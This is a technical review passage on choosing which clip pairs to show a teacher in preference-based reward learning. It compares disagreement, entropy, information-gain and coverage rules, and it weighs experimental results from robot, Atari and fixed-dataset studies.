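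Expected belief change took about ten times as long to compute as query by disagreement, and it did slightly better on three of the four tasks. The benefit over random queries depended heavily on the task. On Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. The two clips in a random pair were often hard to tell apart because many policies behaved almost identically. On Acrobot, a two-link robot that swings up into a handstand, 25 random queries were enough to learn the target policy, which left little room for improvement. On a bicycle-balancing task, active selection also did only slightly better than random.

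The random queries in these experiments came from policies sampled before the learner had received any answers. This is probably a weaker baseline than drawing pairs from the buffer of a policy that is already improving. The simulated teacher also answered using the model that the learner assumed, which favours rules that rely on that model.

Christiano and colleagues followed Wilson's approach to collecting preferences but dropped the assumption that the algorithm can place the robot in any state, so the two clips in a pair usually start from different states. They described their selection rule as similar to the one in Daniel and colleagues' *Active Reward Learning* (2014), since both approximate the uncertainty in the learned reward.

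Research with small reward models continued in robotics. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh et al., 2017) used a model of the environment to synthesise clips for the teacher to compare. This method isn't limited to a pool of candidate clips, but the environment model must be sufficiently accurate. *Asking Easy Questions* (Biyik et al., 2020) scored queries by information gain, using reward models with few enough parameters to sample directly.

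Small reward models often rely on features chosen by a designer. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) give the example of a robot that attaches legs to a chair. The features might be the robot's distance from the chair, the angle of the leg and the orientation of the chair. The algorithm then has only three weights to learn, but it cannot learn a preference about anything the designer left out. Mehta and Losey replaced the weighted features with an ensemble of three neural networks and used it to calculate the same information gain.

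### Votes and probabilities

Disagreement sampling scores each pair by the variance of the members' predictions, but a prediction can be either a vote or a probability. In the version that Shin and colleagues and Zhou and Biyik describe, each member votes for the clip with the higher predicted reward sum. If a fraction $v$ of the members vote for the first clip, the variance is:

$$v(1 - v)$$

Lee and colleagues instead use the variance of the predicted probabilities $p_k$ around their average $\bar p$, which is the disagreement term in the earlier split of an answer's variance. Christiano and colleagues' description fits both versions.

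With three members, the fraction $v$ can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the variance of the votes is either 0 or 2/9, and many pairs tie. Suppose the algorithm must choose 140 queries from 1,400 candidates. If the members disagree on 300 candidates, all 300 share the top score, and the algorithm must choose among them by some other means, such as at random. If the members disagree on only 50, the other 90 queries must come from pairs with unanimous votes, which also tie with one another. The variance can take three different values with five members, and 51 with 100 sampled models.

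Votes also don't reflect how confident each member is. Predictions of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote and receive the maximum score of 2/9, although all three are close to 0.5 and their variance is only about 0.0001. Predictions of 0.55, 0.99 and 0.99 produce a unanimous vote and a score of 0, although their variance is 0.043. Using the variance of the probabilities therefore ranks pairs more finely, particularly in small ensembles.

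### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is, in bits. If the first clip wins with probability $p$, the entropy is:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p)\log_2(1 - p)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy $H$ of 1 bit, and an answer with a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Entropy sampling chooses the pairs with the highest $H$, which are those whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

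This rule works without an ensemble. Lee and colleagues calculate the entropy from a single reward model, so the rule picks the pairs with the smallest gap between the two predicted reward sums. Zhou and Biyik calculate it from the average prediction of all their sampled models, which can give a different result. If three models predict preference probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, their average has an entropy of 1 bit, while the model that predicts 0.05 has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

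Information gain starts with the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the members' separate predictions. For $K$ members:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

This is the disagreement part of the same split, measured in bits rather than as a variance. Choosing experiments by expected information goes back at least to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

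Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward model, although the formula contains only uncertainty about the teacher's answer. The members that predict 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 illustrate that both calculations give the same result. If each member is equally likely to be right, the uncertainty about which one is right is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If the teacher prefers the first clip, Bayes' rule weights each member by the probability it gave to that answer. Their chances of being right become 3%, 33% and 63%, which leaves 1.11 bits of uncertainty. The opposite answer reverses these chances and leaves the same uncertainty, so the expected reduction is 0.48 bits. The formula also gives 0.48 bits, which is 1 bit minus the average of 0.29, 1 and 0.29.

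The version based on answers is much easier to use with neural networks because it needs only the predicted preferences, not a probability distribution over thousands of weights. But it treats the sampled models as if they were the only possible ones. Zhou and Biyik note that the estimate approaches the true information gain only as the number of sampled models grows without limit, so an ensemble of three gives a rough estimate.

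The following table compares the scores of four pairs. In the votes column, a prediction of exactly 0.5 counts as a vote for the second clip.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Variance of votes | Variance of probabilities | Entropy of the average (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 2/9 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
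| D | 0.01, 0.01, 0.3 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Entropy sampling gives a high score to any pair whose answer is hard to predict, whatever the reason, so it scores A and B equally, while all the other rules rank B higher. Mehta and Losey describe information gain as a search for pairs on which each member is confident but the members disagree about which clip is better. The most confident members in B fit this description.

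The variance of probabilities and information gain rank C and D in opposite orders. The variance treats a difference between 0.6 and 0.7 in the same way as one between 0.01 and 0.11. Information gain gives more weight to differences near 0 or 1, where the same change in probability corresponds to a much larger change in the odds. It is roughly proportional to the share of the answer's total variance that comes from disagreement:

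$$I \approx \frac{0.72}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2$$

This share is about 13% for C and 20% for D. The approximation works well when the members' predictions are fairly close together. It gives 0.09 bits for C and 0.14 bits for D, which match the exact values to two decimal places. For B, it gives 0.39 bits, while the exact value is 0.48.

Most of the information in D comes from the less likely answer, that the first clip wins. The members' average predicted probability of this answer is 11%, and it would raise the chance that the third member is right from 33% to 94%. In C, the less likely answer has a 20% chance and would raise the third member's chance of being right to only 67%.

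Pairs like D are therefore more vulnerable to the teacher's mistakes, since a wrong answer looks like strong evidence. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers reduces this problem. If the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, the predictions for D become 0.059, 0.059 and 0.32, and its information gain falls from 0.14 to 0.08 bits. C's falls from 0.09 to 0.06 bits, so D still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin.

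None of these scores takes the policy into account. In the example of the robot that never lies on its back, an answer that settled the size of the penalty would provide a full bit of information, the maximum for a choice between two clips, without improving the policy. Akrour and colleagues made the same distinction, describing learning an accurate utility function as only a means to learning a good policy.

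### Coverage and hybrid rules

Coverage sampling ignores the reward model and tries to represent the whole candidate pool with a small set of pairs. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues join all the states from both clips into one long vector $z$. For a robot with 17 state variables and clips of 50 steps, each pair becomes a vector of 1,700 numbers. From a pool $\mathcal{G}$, the rule looks for a set $C$ of $N$ pairs, called centres, that makes the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest centre as small as possible:

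$$\min_{C \subset \mathcal{G},\; |C| = N}\; \max_{q \in \mathcal{G}}\; \min_{c \in C} \lVert z_q - z_c \rVert$$

Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large pools, so Lee and colleagues use a greedy method. A standard greedy method for this problem repeatedly adds the candidate that is farthest from its nearest centre. For example, if the candidates lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the method starts at 0, it adds 10 and then 2, which leaves every candidate within 1 of a centre.

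This rule spreads the queries over different situations, but distance between states is an imperfect measure of difference. Two clips of the same gait can be far apart if they start at different points in the stride. Swapping the two clips in a pair also changes the vector, even though the teacher would face the same comparison. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to matter little, because the algorithm is unlikely to draw the same two clips in both orders. Coverage also requires many distance calculations, which they found slowed down selection.

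Hybrid rules combine coverage with one of the uncertainty scores. The algorithm draws a large pool of pairs, shortlists those with the highest disagreement or entropy, and then uses coverage to choose the final queries from the shortlist. For example, it could reduce 1,400 candidates to the 420 with the highest disagreement and then use coverage to choose 140 of them. A larger shortlist gives coverage more weight. In this example, the rule would be identical to disagreement sampling if the shortlist held only 140 pairs, and to coverage sampling if it held all 1,400.

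## Selected and uniform queries compared during robot training

An uncertainty score estimates how much a reward model will learn from the answer to a query. To test whether selecting queries by this score also makes the robot behave better, researchers run the whole training loop with each selection rule and compare the policies' returns under the true reward.

These comparisons are noisy because small differences can grow during training. A few early answers change the reward model, which changes the policy, which changes the clips available for later queries. Two runs with the same rule can therefore end with quite different policies. Researchers run each rule with several random seeds and compare the averages, but each run takes a lot of computing, and the studies below used three to ten runs per rule.

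### The first ablation

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one component of their method at a time. A scripted teacher answered the queries. On eight simulated robots, ranging from a simple pendulum to the four-legged Ant, each run used 700 labels and each result is an average of five runs. On seven Atari games, each run used 5,500 labels and nearly every result is an average of three runs.

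Three of the conditions bear on query selection:

| Condition | Reward models | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3 | Highest disagreement |
| Random queries | 3 | Uniform sampling |
| No ensemble | 1 | Uniform sampling |

Only the comparison between the full method and "random queries" isolates the effect of the selection rule. The "no ensemble" condition also used random queries, because a single reward model has no disagreement to measure. If that condition does worse than the full method, the cause could be the selection rule, the loss of averaging over three predictions, or both.

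Disagreement sampling did not help consistently. Christiano and colleagues claim no overall benefit for it and write that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". They plot learning curves for each task but do not name the affected tasks in the text.

The harm on some tasks could be partly due to chance. If the selection rule had no effect, it would still do worse than uniform sampling on about half of the 15 tasks, and with three or five runs per task, some of those gaps would look substantial. But a large and consistent benefit would probably have shown up across so many tasks, even with few runs on each.

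The labelling schedule also limited how much selection could help. On the robots, 175 of the 700 labels came from clips of an untrained policy at the beginning. The reward models had few or no answers to learn from at that stage, so their disagreement mostly reflected their random starting weights. After that, the query rate fell steadily, to half its initial level after two million steps. Many of the queries therefore came while the ensemble's disagreement was still a poor basis for choosing them. This matters less for the Atari results, where only 500 of the 5,500 labels came from the untrained policy.

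### Back to uniform sampling on Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dropped disagreement sampling in the next large Atari study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games. Each agent first imitated recordings of human play, then learned from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. The largest budget was 6,800 labels, with 500 for clips from the imitating policy and the rest for clips from later training.

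Ibarz and colleagues drew all clips uniformly at random. They write that they would ideally have chosen clips by the reward model's uncertainty, but that the ensemble estimates from the 2017 method did not improve on uniform sampling and slowed the reward model's updates. If selecting clips by uncertainty doesn't produce better policies, uniform sampling is the sensible choice because it is simpler.

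Three of the six authors had also worked on the 2017 method, so they had no obvious reason to prefer uniform sampling. Still, their evidence is hard to weigh because they report the result in one sentence, without scores or a list of games, and don't specify whether they ran a new comparison or were referring to the 2017 ablation. Their agents also began with some skill from imitation, so even the earliest random clips showed purposeful play. The result may not carry over to a robot that starts with random movements.

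### Gains on a four-legged robot

The strongest evidence for selecting queries comes from Quadruped, the simulated four-legged robot. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement or entropy worked better than uniform sampling. They used a scripted teacher, 1,400 queries and ten runs per rule. With all three rules, the reward came from an ensemble of three models, so the benefit did not come from adding an ensemble.

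The same test on two simpler robots, Walker and Cheetah, showed no extra gain from selection. This may be weak evidence against selection, because with 1,400 queries PEBBLE already performed as well on both robots as an agent trained on the true reward. If uniform sampling also reaches that level, a better rule could still speed up learning but has almost no room to improve the final policy. On Quadruped, there was room for improvement.

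The experiments also spread their queries differently over time. Lee and colleagues asked 140 queries per session on Walker and Cheetah but 70 on Quadruped, with 20,000 steps between sessions on all three robots. The same budget therefore lasted 20 sessions on Quadruped and 10 on the other two. More sessions give a selection rule more chances to respond to new answers and to the improving policy, so some of the difference between robots could come from this schedule rather than from task difficulty.

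On simulated robot arms, the results again varied by task. Lee and colleagues found little difference between the rules on Drawer Close and Window Open, which they describe as simpler. The uncertainty rules generally did better on the other four tasks, which were opening a door, opening a drawer, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. The main runs on the arm tasks used much larger query budgets than those on the locomotion tasks, from 2,500 queries on the easier arm tasks to 50,000 on the harder ones.

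PEBBLE used entropy sampling by default, and the older on-policy method used disagreement sampling. Since neither sampled queries uniformly, PEBBLE's advantage over the older method is not evidence for or against uniform sampling.

### Six rules on the same robot

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues used Quadruped again to test more selection rules. They compared uniform sampling with disagreement, entropy, coverage, and two hybrids that used coverage to choose among the most uncertain pairs. They ran PEBBLE ten times with each rule, at budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. They summarised the runs with the interquartile mean, which averages roughly the middle half of the results so that one unusually good or bad run has little influence.

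Disagreement and entropy sampling did best. Coverage did not improve on uniform sampling, and the hybrids did worse than the uncertainty rules alone. Hybrid rules are meant to keep the algorithm from querying near-identical pairs, so this result suggests either that repetition was not a serious problem on Quadruped or that the distance between two lists of robot states is a poor way to detect it.

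These results also reduce the concern about the session schedule in the PEBBLE experiments. B-Pref spread the Quadruped budget over only 10 sessions of 100 or 200 queries each, and the uncertainty rules still performed better.

Lee and colleagues then compared the answers that each rule's queries received, using the scripted teacher that declares a tie when two clips have similar true rewards. The threshold for a tie rises as the policy improves. If the current policy earns 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 30, and the teacher declares a tie when the rewards of two clips differ by less than 3. With a budget of 2,000 queries, the uncertainty rules' queries produced more ties than the other rules' queries, but the policies trained with the uncertainty rules earned higher returns.

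Lee and colleagues expect that the uncertain queries were more informative. Even a tie can train a reward model, because it pushes the predicted preference towards 0.5. Suppose three members predict 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 for a pair. A tie leaves the middle member unchanged but gives each of the other two an error of 0.45, almost as large as the error of 0.5 that a clear answer gives an undecided member. It also brings the members' predictions closer together. But if all three already predict 0.5, the tie changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that ties give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common.

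Another possible explanation is that drawing more ties was itself an advantage, since PEBBLE did better on Quadruped with the teacher that declares ties than with one that always picked the better clip. This cannot explain the whole benefit, because the uncertainty rules also beat uniform sampling in the earlier PEBBLE experiment, where the teacher had no threshold for declaring ties.

B-Pref compares selection rules only on Quadruped. Its benchmark also covers Walker and two robot-arm tasks, but the main experiments on all four tasks use disagreement sampling for every method. These experiments test how well PEBBLE performs with different kinds of teacher, but not whether random queries would have done worse on the other three tasks or whether a teacher's mistakes reduce the benefit of selection there.

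Lee and colleagues also varied when the teacher answered queries. With the total number of queries fixed, they compared equal-sized sessions with sessions that started twice as large and then shrank, and with sessions that started half as large and then grew. Over ten runs with a perfect teacher, neither alternative gave a large gain in most environments. All three schedules spread the queries across training, so this result does not conflict with Christiano and colleagues' finding that asking every query at the start led to poor performance.

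### Later choices of rule

Some later researchers adopted disagreement sampling without publishing a new comparison. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) trains reward models to predict a compressed description of the robot's next state as well as the teacher's answers. It uses disagreement sampling in every experiment, on the grounds that this reliably gave the best policies of all the rules in B-Pref. An extended version, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), gives the same reason.

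Neither paper gives figures with this statement, which may describe the researchers' own trials or the published B-Pref results, so it adds little independent evidence. Because the researchers used the same rule throughout, their experiments cannot show how uniform sampling would have performed.

The experiments also show how much changes other than query selection can affect the return. With 500 labels, PEBBLE's return on Quadruped averaged 56% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. When Metcalf and colleagues added the prediction task, the average rose to 110%. The selection rule was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from a better way of training the reward model.

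Smaller label budgets would give query selection a fairer test on the simpler robots. Metcalf and colleagues report that PEBBLE's average on Walker was 74% of the true-reward return with 500 labels and 21% with 50. On Cheetah, it was 86% and 35%. These budgets leave plenty of room for a better selection rule to improve returns, unlike the 1,400 queries in the original PEBBLE comparison. However, selection may not help more with so few labels, because a poorly trained ensemble may also be bad at identifying useful queries.

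### Which clips, and how much they show

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of selecting queries with that of making the clips longer. They trained robots for several teachers with conflicting aims. In their Cheetah task, one scripted teacher preferred fast running and the other a slow gait that saved energy. The algorithm learned a separate reward model for each teacher and trained a set of policies that balanced the two rewards in different ways.

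Adikari and colleagues sampled queries uniformly by default. For the ablation, they instead used an entropy rule that chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as the number of queries, the same ratio as in the 2017 method. Over five seeds, entropy sampling performed consistently but modestly better. They concluded that uniform sampling achieved most of the available return without the extra computation.

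In a separate test, Adikari and colleagues gave each teacher 300 queries and varied the length of the clips. Policies trained with shorter clips improved faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps. Those trained with 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving. The researchers concluded that the amount of behaviour in each query matters significantly more than which clips the algorithm selects.

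The two tests are not evenly matched, however, because changing the clip length also changes how much behaviour the teacher sees, while changing the selection rule does not. Over 300 queries, the teacher sees 30,000 steps with 50-step clips, 21,000 with 35-step clips and only 600 with single steps, which is 98% fewer than with 50-step clips. The size of the length effect therefore depends heavily on how short the shortest clips are. Choosing between 35 and 50 steps makes a much smaller difference than choosing between one step and 50.

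Other experiments support the direction of the length effect. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues found that longer segments gave better results than single steps on Quadruped, with ten runs per setting. Clips also worked better than single frames in the 2017 robot experiments. But longer clips may take a person more time to judge, so a fair comparison for human teachers would need to fix their total time as well as the number of queries.

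As written, LEMUR's algorithm draws its query clips from the buffer filled during exploratory pre-training, not from the experience that the policies collect later, which may have limited the benefit of selection. New answers could still affect which clips the entropy rule selected, but none of those clips could show new behaviour. In PEBBLE, the buffer grows throughout training, so later sessions can include clips of the improving policy.

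The benefit of selection may also depend on whether the model has already been trained. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, instead of a reward model. One of its ablations, with 10,000 labels, three ensemble members and five seeds, gives the uniform baseline the same number of labels per training step, so only the selection differs. For models trained from scratch, *RENEW* describes little advantage over uniform sampling. It suggests that uncertainty is then about equally high everywhere, whereas a model that has already learned from recorded data has more distinct gaps for selection to target. This idea would need testing on reward models before it could explain the robot results, since selection helped on Quadruped even though the reward models there also started from scratch.

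### How far the results generalise

The following table brings together the comparisons made during policy training. The last column compares each rule with uniform sampling.

| Study | Tasks | Labels per run | Runs per rule | Rules tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 8 simulated robots | 700 | 5 | Disagreement | Mixed, with worse performance on some tasks across the robots and games |
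| Christiano and colleagues | 7 Atari games | 5,500 | 3 | Disagreement | Covered by the same overall statement |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari | Up to 6,800 in the main experiments | 3 in the main experiments | Disagreement | No improvement, and slower updates |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Quadruped | 1,400 | 10 | Disagreement, entropy | Both better |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Walker, Cheetah | 1,400 | 10 | Disagreement, entropy | No extra gain |
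| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Robot-arm tasks | Varies by task | 10 | Disagreement, entropy | Little difference on two simpler tasks, generally better on the others |
| Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | Quadruped | 1,000 and 2,000 | 10 | Disagreement, entropy, coverage, two hybrids | Disagreement and entropy better, coverage no better |
| Adikari and colleagues | Cheetah with two conflicting teachers | 3,900 per teacher by default | 5 | Entropy | Modest gain |

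The number of runs limits how small a benefit these studies could detect. In the experiments of Metcalf and colleagues, the average return of 56% on Quadruped had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across ten seeds. If the results of other rules vary about as much, a standard t-test at the 5% significance level with ten runs per rule has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 28 points. For the same chance, the difference would have to be about 42 points with five runs per rule and about 64 points with three.

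Even with ten runs, a rule would have to raise the return by half, from 56% to 84%, for the test to be likely to detect it. Detecting an improvement of one tenth, from 56% to about 62%, would take around 220 runs per rule. A report of "no extra gain" on a single task therefore doesn't rule out a benefit that would matter to someone paying for labels, or a small loss. Tasks with less variable results need fewer runs, and averaging over many tasks helps if the rule has a similar effect on all of them.

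The benefit on Quadruped is the best-supported positive result. It appeared at three budgets, for two uncertainty rules and under different session schedules, with ten runs for each rule. But Lee, Smith and Abbeel worked on both sets of experiments and used the same base algorithm, so the second set is not an independent replication. A different group found the modest gain in LEMUR, but on only one task with five seeds.

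Lee and colleagues deliberately excluded from B-Pref camera images and sparse rewards, which a robot receives only at rare events such as completing a task. The robots in B-Pref learn from joint angles and similar measurements, and their true rewards change at nearly every step. Selection could matter more with sparse rewards, because most random pairs would contain no rewarded event and end in a tie. Some Atari games have sparse rewards, but the reports on the Atari experiments do not give separate results for those games in the text.

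Nearly all the evidence also comes from scripted teachers. The exception is the remark by Ibarz and colleagues, which does not specify who or what answered the queries. A person may find the most uncertain pairs harder to judge and make more mistakes on them, which could reduce or reverse a benefit measured with a scripted teacher.

These results justify trying disagreement or entropy sampling on a difficult locomotion task with a reliable teacher, especially if the system already trains an ensemble, but they do not establish an average benefit across robot tasks. Shin and colleagues also found an advantage for disagreement sampling on HalfCheetah in tests on fixed data. Such tests avoid some of the noise from policy training, but they leave out how each answer affects the robot's later behaviour.

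## Selected and random queries compared on fixed data and in language models

During robot training, each answer affects which clips are available for later queries. Researchers can remove this effect by recording all the trajectories in advance. Every rule then chooses from the same pool of clips, so any difference between the resulting reward models comes from the choice of queries or from chance.

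Fixed pools also reduce the computation needed for experiments, because researchers can score a reward model by how well it predicts the teacher's answers to unseen pairs, without training a policy. If they want a policy, they can train one afterwards with offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from the recorded steps.

### Ensembles and dropout on recorded data

In an early comparison of this kind, Shin and colleagues tested disagreement sampling and information gain, each with an ensemble of seven reward models and, separately, with 30 dropout samples from a single model. A scripted teacher answered the queries. After 5 to 15 rounds of queries, they used the learned reward to label every recorded step and trained a policy on the labelled data with an offline algorithm.

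The scores below are averages of three runs on the five tasks where a constant reward gave clearly worse policies than the true reward did. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a policy that acts at random.

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
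| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Highway merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
| Average | 87.1 | 97.5 | 102.3 | 71.9 | 69.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four of the five tasks, and random queries did best on highway merging. Shin and colleagues incorrectly report five out of five in their conclusion. Information gain has the highest average only because of its kitchen score. On the other four tasks, it averaged 88 and random queries averaged 89. Dropout did worse than random queries in nine of ten comparisons, so choosing queries actively can do harm if the uncertainty estimates are poor.

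Three runs per task are too few to measure these gaps well. Shin and colleagues also report interquartile means, which reduce the lead of ensemble disagreement over random queries from 15 points to 7 on the small maze, from 15 to 1 on the medium maze and from 18 to 2 on HalfCheetah. On the kitchen task, the lead grows from 25 to 63.

The ranking also depended on the offline algorithm. The scores in the table come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to high returns. With conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, ensemble disagreement scored lower than random queries on both mazes (55 against 87 on the small one and 33 against 41 on the medium one). Information gain with an ensemble beat random queries on both.

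The reward models improved more consistently than the policies. After ten rounds of queries, reward models trained on queries chosen by ensemble disagreement ranked unseen pairs more accurately than those trained on random queries on all six tasks tested. Their accuracy was 94% against 87% on HalfCheetah and 78% against 69% on the medium maze. Dropout disagreement also gave more accurate reward models than random queries on all six tasks, but its policies were usually worse. One likely reason is that the accuracy test counts every pair of clips equally, while a policy depends most on the rewards of the few behaviours it might adopt.

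On HalfCheetah, Shin and colleagues varied the number of random queries that came before the actively selected ones. Selecting queries by ensemble disagreement helped most after 50 random queries and less after 25 or 100. They suggest that 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selection.

Shin and colleagues also ran a small test with people. Six participants each labelled 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and each method then trained on 15 of the 100. Random selection led to an average return of 119.8 and ensemble disagreement to 117.3, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. With all 600 labels pooled, the two methods were nearly equal, at 122.5 and 122.6. Shin and colleagues expect selection to matter more with a larger pool. However, their pool already had almost seven candidates per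 query, not far below the ten that Christiano and colleagues used, so its size may not fully explain why selection made little difference.

### Disagreement about rewards or about returns

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that disagreement sampling can waste queries on parts of the reward function that do not affect the best policy. In their example, two actions end the episode and earn an uncertain reward between −1 and 1. Two other actions earn a known reward of 0 but lead to states with high returns. Disagreement sampling would select queries about the first two actions, although the best policy takes neither.

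Their own rule trains a value function for each reward model. A value function predicts the return from a state onwards, so it includes rewards that arrive after the clip ends. For two clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and two value functions $V_1$ and $V_2$, the score is:

$$\left| \left(V_1(\tau_1) - V_2(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_1(\tau_2) - V_2(\tau_2)\right) \right|$$

Suppose $V_1$ gives the two clips values of 10 and 4, while $V_2$ gives them 5 and 9. $V_1$ puts the first clip 6 points ahead and $V_2$ puts it 4 points behind, so the score is |6 − (−4)|, or 10. If $V_2$ gave them 5 and −1 instead, both functions would put the first clip 6 points ahead and the score would be 0. The rule still measures ensemble disagreement, but about returns instead of rewards.

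Yang and colleagues compared the rules on simulated robot-arm tasks with a limit of ten queries. Each dataset held 1,000 trajectories, 950 of them from a policy that chose random actions 80% of the time. The three conditions below used the same method to train the final policy, so they differ only in their queries.

| Task | Random queries | Reward disagreement | OPRIDE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
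| Bin picking | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button press (wall) | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door close | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet close | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Reward disagreement beat random queries on three of the seven tasks and scored about one point lower on average. OPRIDE's rule did best on all seven, with an average lead of 25 points over random queries. Much of that lead came from peg insertion and sweeping, and the average across the other five tasks was 13 points.

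Ten queries are a hard test for any ensemble-based rule, because it must make its first few choices with almost no answers. The reward-disagreement condition also seems to have used only two reward models, as OPRIDE does. But OPRIDE's rule did well under the same limits, so they cannot fully explain why reward disagreement failed to help. The result supports the argument that the uncertainty that matters is about returns.

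Yang and colleagues' comparisons of OPRIDE with other complete methods are less useful for judging query selection, because the methods differed in more than their selection rules. OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 30 for Shin and colleagues' method, but that baseline apparently chose only three of its ten queries actively and trained its policy differently. In a test with human labels, 15 people with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs per Atari game. OPRIDE scored highest on all five games, for example 257 on Breakout against 126 for Shin and colleagues' method.

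### Five kinds of uncertainty estimate

The largest of these tests, by Zhou and Biyik, used 12 recorded datasets covering simulated legged robots, mazes and a robot hand that twirls a pen. They tested an ensemble, dropout, the Laplace approximation, last-layer sampling and their own subspace Kalman filter. Each method began with eight labelled pairs, then received 60 more, chosen either at random or by information gain. With 12 seeds per dataset, each condition had 144 runs, many more than in the robot-training experiments. The scripted teacher drew its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula and made mistakes on roughly 5 to 15% of pairs.

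Zhou and Biyik scored each reward model on 3,000 unseen pairs by the average log probability it gave the teacher's answers. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores −0.69, and a perfect one scores 0. They then took the normalised area under each learning curve, so both faster learning and higher final accuracy raise a method's score.

The first two columns of results below give Zhou and Biyik's comparison of selected with random queries. The last two put every condition on one scale, with the Kalman filter and selected queries at zero. The scores for random queries on that scale come from subtracting their reported differences, so rounding could shift them by about 0.01.

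| Method | Gain from selection | p-value | Score with selected queries | Score with random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace Kalman filter | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.25 | −0.23 |

The ensemble gained far more from query selection than any other method did. This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary ensemble of reward models can find informative queries in a fixed pool. Dropout gained nothing, as in Shin and colleagues' tests, and the Kalman filter performed only as well with selected queries as with random ones.

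However, the ensemble with selected queries still scored slightly lower than the Kalman filter with random ones. Compared with the ensemble on random queries, switching to the Kalman filter improved the score by 0.16, while selecting the ensemble's queries improved it by 0.12. The ensemble may have gained so much from selection partly because it learned poorly from random queries. Zhou and Biyik suspect that methods that rely heavily on gradient descent overfit the eight initial labels, and well-chosen queries could correct some of that overfitting. If so, a better-regularised ensemble might gain less from selection.

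The Kalman filter still predicted preferences best when Zhou and Biyik gave every method five samples, so its higher score does not come only from sampling 100 reward models instead of five.

### Other rules and human answers

In Zhou and Biyik's comparison of selection rules, information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. The two most accurate methods, the Kalman filter and last-layer sampling, did no better with disagreement or entropy sampling than with random queries. With disagreement sampling, the Kalman filter did especially badly on two datasets, one of human pen-twirling and one of a large maze, which lowered its average.

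In B-Pref, by contrast, disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped. The two findings are compatible because B-Pref measured the returns of policies trained with an ensemble on one robot. B-Pref also used the variance of probabilities, while Zhou and Biyik used the variance of votes.

Zhou and Biyik trained reward models on three tasks with camera images, starting from 150 labelled pairs because the networks were larger. Active queries gave mixed results across the tasks, but the Kalman filter showed a promising improvement overall.

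Zhou and Biyik then repeated the main comparison with crowd-sourced human labels, using five seeds on each of the 12 tasks. No method did better with selected queries than with random ones, and none predicted the human answers well. They think this is because the labels came from many people with different preferences. If two people would answer the same query differently, a single reward function cannot predict both answers, and a selection rule may waste queries on this disagreement, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

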